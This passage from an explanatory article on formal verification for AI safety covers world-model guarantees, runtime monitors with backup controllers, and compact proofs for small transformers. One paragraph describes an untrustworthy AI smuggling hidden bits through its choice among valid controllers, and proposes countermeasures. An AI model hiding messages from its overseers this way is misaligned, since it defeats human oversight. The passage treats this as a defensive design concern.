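However, a sequence that codes for a toxin, or for a virus that attacks crops, could pass this check. The proof about human infection would still be correct, but it would not cover these harms, however tight its bound. The specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' DNA example does include toxic chemicals. An engineer has to think of each harm, or describe harm broadly enough to include it, before a verifier can bound it.

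Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that world models can support strong guarantees. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, measuring a system's initial state accurately enough would be very hard. Dickson points out, in a passage Ammann quotes, that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software and not the landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one proposal in biology would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

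Ammann replies that a model can use ranges instead of exact initial values. Robust control has done this for decades, so this is a good answer to the objection about measurement. Ranges don't help with a mechanism that nobody has discovered, because the model has no variable for it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only needs a model accurate enough for one plan to work, while a verifier has to cover every plan. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

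They also suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this gives:

| Running time | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 92% |
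| 30 days | 7% |
| 1 year | Practically 0% |

The guarantee becomes vacuous within a year, even if the model never fails. Proving safety for one hour at a time doesn't solve this by itself, because the small chances of error add up over the year.

Ammann suggests combining short proofs with a backup controller and a monitor that compares the model with incoming data. In the design she describes, the system checks at each step whether the backup could still restore safety if the main controller ran for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over. The proof then has to cover only a short period, however complicated the main controller is. But this works only if a backup can restore safety, and some actions, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, can't be undone.

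Ammann accepts that the approach suits only some uses of AI. She recommends it for well-understood systems without chaotic behaviour, such as grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

### Shorter proofs for small transformers

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier may be unable to give a useful bound for a large network. The networks in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than an advanced language model has. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether understanding how a network works can reduce the computation a proof requires. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

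"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents proofs about the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each was trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single layer with one *attention head*, which determines how much each number contributes to the output. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs. The proofs put a lower limit on this accuracy, and therefore an upper limit on the error rate.

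The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks use a simple procedure. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number 1 smaller, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies that number to the output, and the order of the numbers has little effect on this process.

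This suggested a shorter proof that checks only inputs whose four numbers have at most three distinct values. That is enough because these networks get an input right if they get certain simpler inputs right, each made only from numbers in the original. Still shorter proofs bound some parts of the network separately to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Error rate not ruled out |
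|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Bound parts separately, keeping some dependence | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Bound parts separately, without keeping it | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |

If the network needs to be right 90% of the time, the second proof is enough and takes about four million times less computation than the first. The last two proofs are inconclusive, though the network easily meets the requirement.

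The third and fourth proofs take about the same amount of computation, but their bounds differ because of the same lost dependence that made the trolley's bound grow. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is z, so it can't fall below −0.1. If we bound the parts separately, we get a lower bound of 0 − 10.1 = −10.1. If we first move the second part's average over z, which is −y, into the first part, the y terms cancel and the lower bound is −0.1. This helps when a part varies a lot with one input and little with another, and the researchers knew from studying the weights that this was the case here.

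More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. Some proofs approximate the table of attention scores with a single pattern. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely the table fitted this pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

The method bounded combined errors poorly. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and approximating the finished table causes little error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound became vacuous. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a large network could behave well even if no short proof can show it.

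They suggest that future work might replace the worst-case assumption with an estimate of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a valid bound. Their existing proofs, like the drone's PAC-Bayes bound, limit an average and give little information about any particular input.

Later researchers have used compact proofs to judge explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends the method because a good explanation should lead to a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Judging explanations this way doesn't require a bound tight enough for a safety argument.

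### Asking the AI for a simpler controller

Another response is to leave the large network unverified and have it write a smaller program. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to replace neural networks in deployed systems with conventional software that AI writes and a proof checker can verify. Omohundro expects AI systems to produce such software and its safety proofs "rapidly and cheaply" before long. The verifier then has to bound only the finished controller, whatever the size of the network that wrote it, and the controller isn't deployed unless the AI supplies a proof.

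An untrustworthy AI might still use its choice of controller to pass hidden information. If 1,024 controllers satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry up to 10 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. Where that is too difficult, she would limit how many bits the choice can carry.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he argues that it can't replace work on making general AI systems safe. He thinks developers who restricted themselves to verified tools would be uncompetitive.

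Dalrymple's original plan allowed for guaranteed systems to fall short of unrestricted ones. In his simplified model, countries could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. This answers the objection only if countries can reach such an agreement, and Ammann is less hopeful about that in the revised plan.

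How much performance a simpler controller gives up depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. A short program that picks legal moves at random is easy to verify but would lose to any competent player. In spacecraft docking, the certified controllers of Kresse and colleagues earned average rewards within 4% of the uncertified network's. That work could rely on a model with four state variables and an agreed speed limit. By contrast, the guaranteed AI system that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for medical diagnosis would need a model of the human body.
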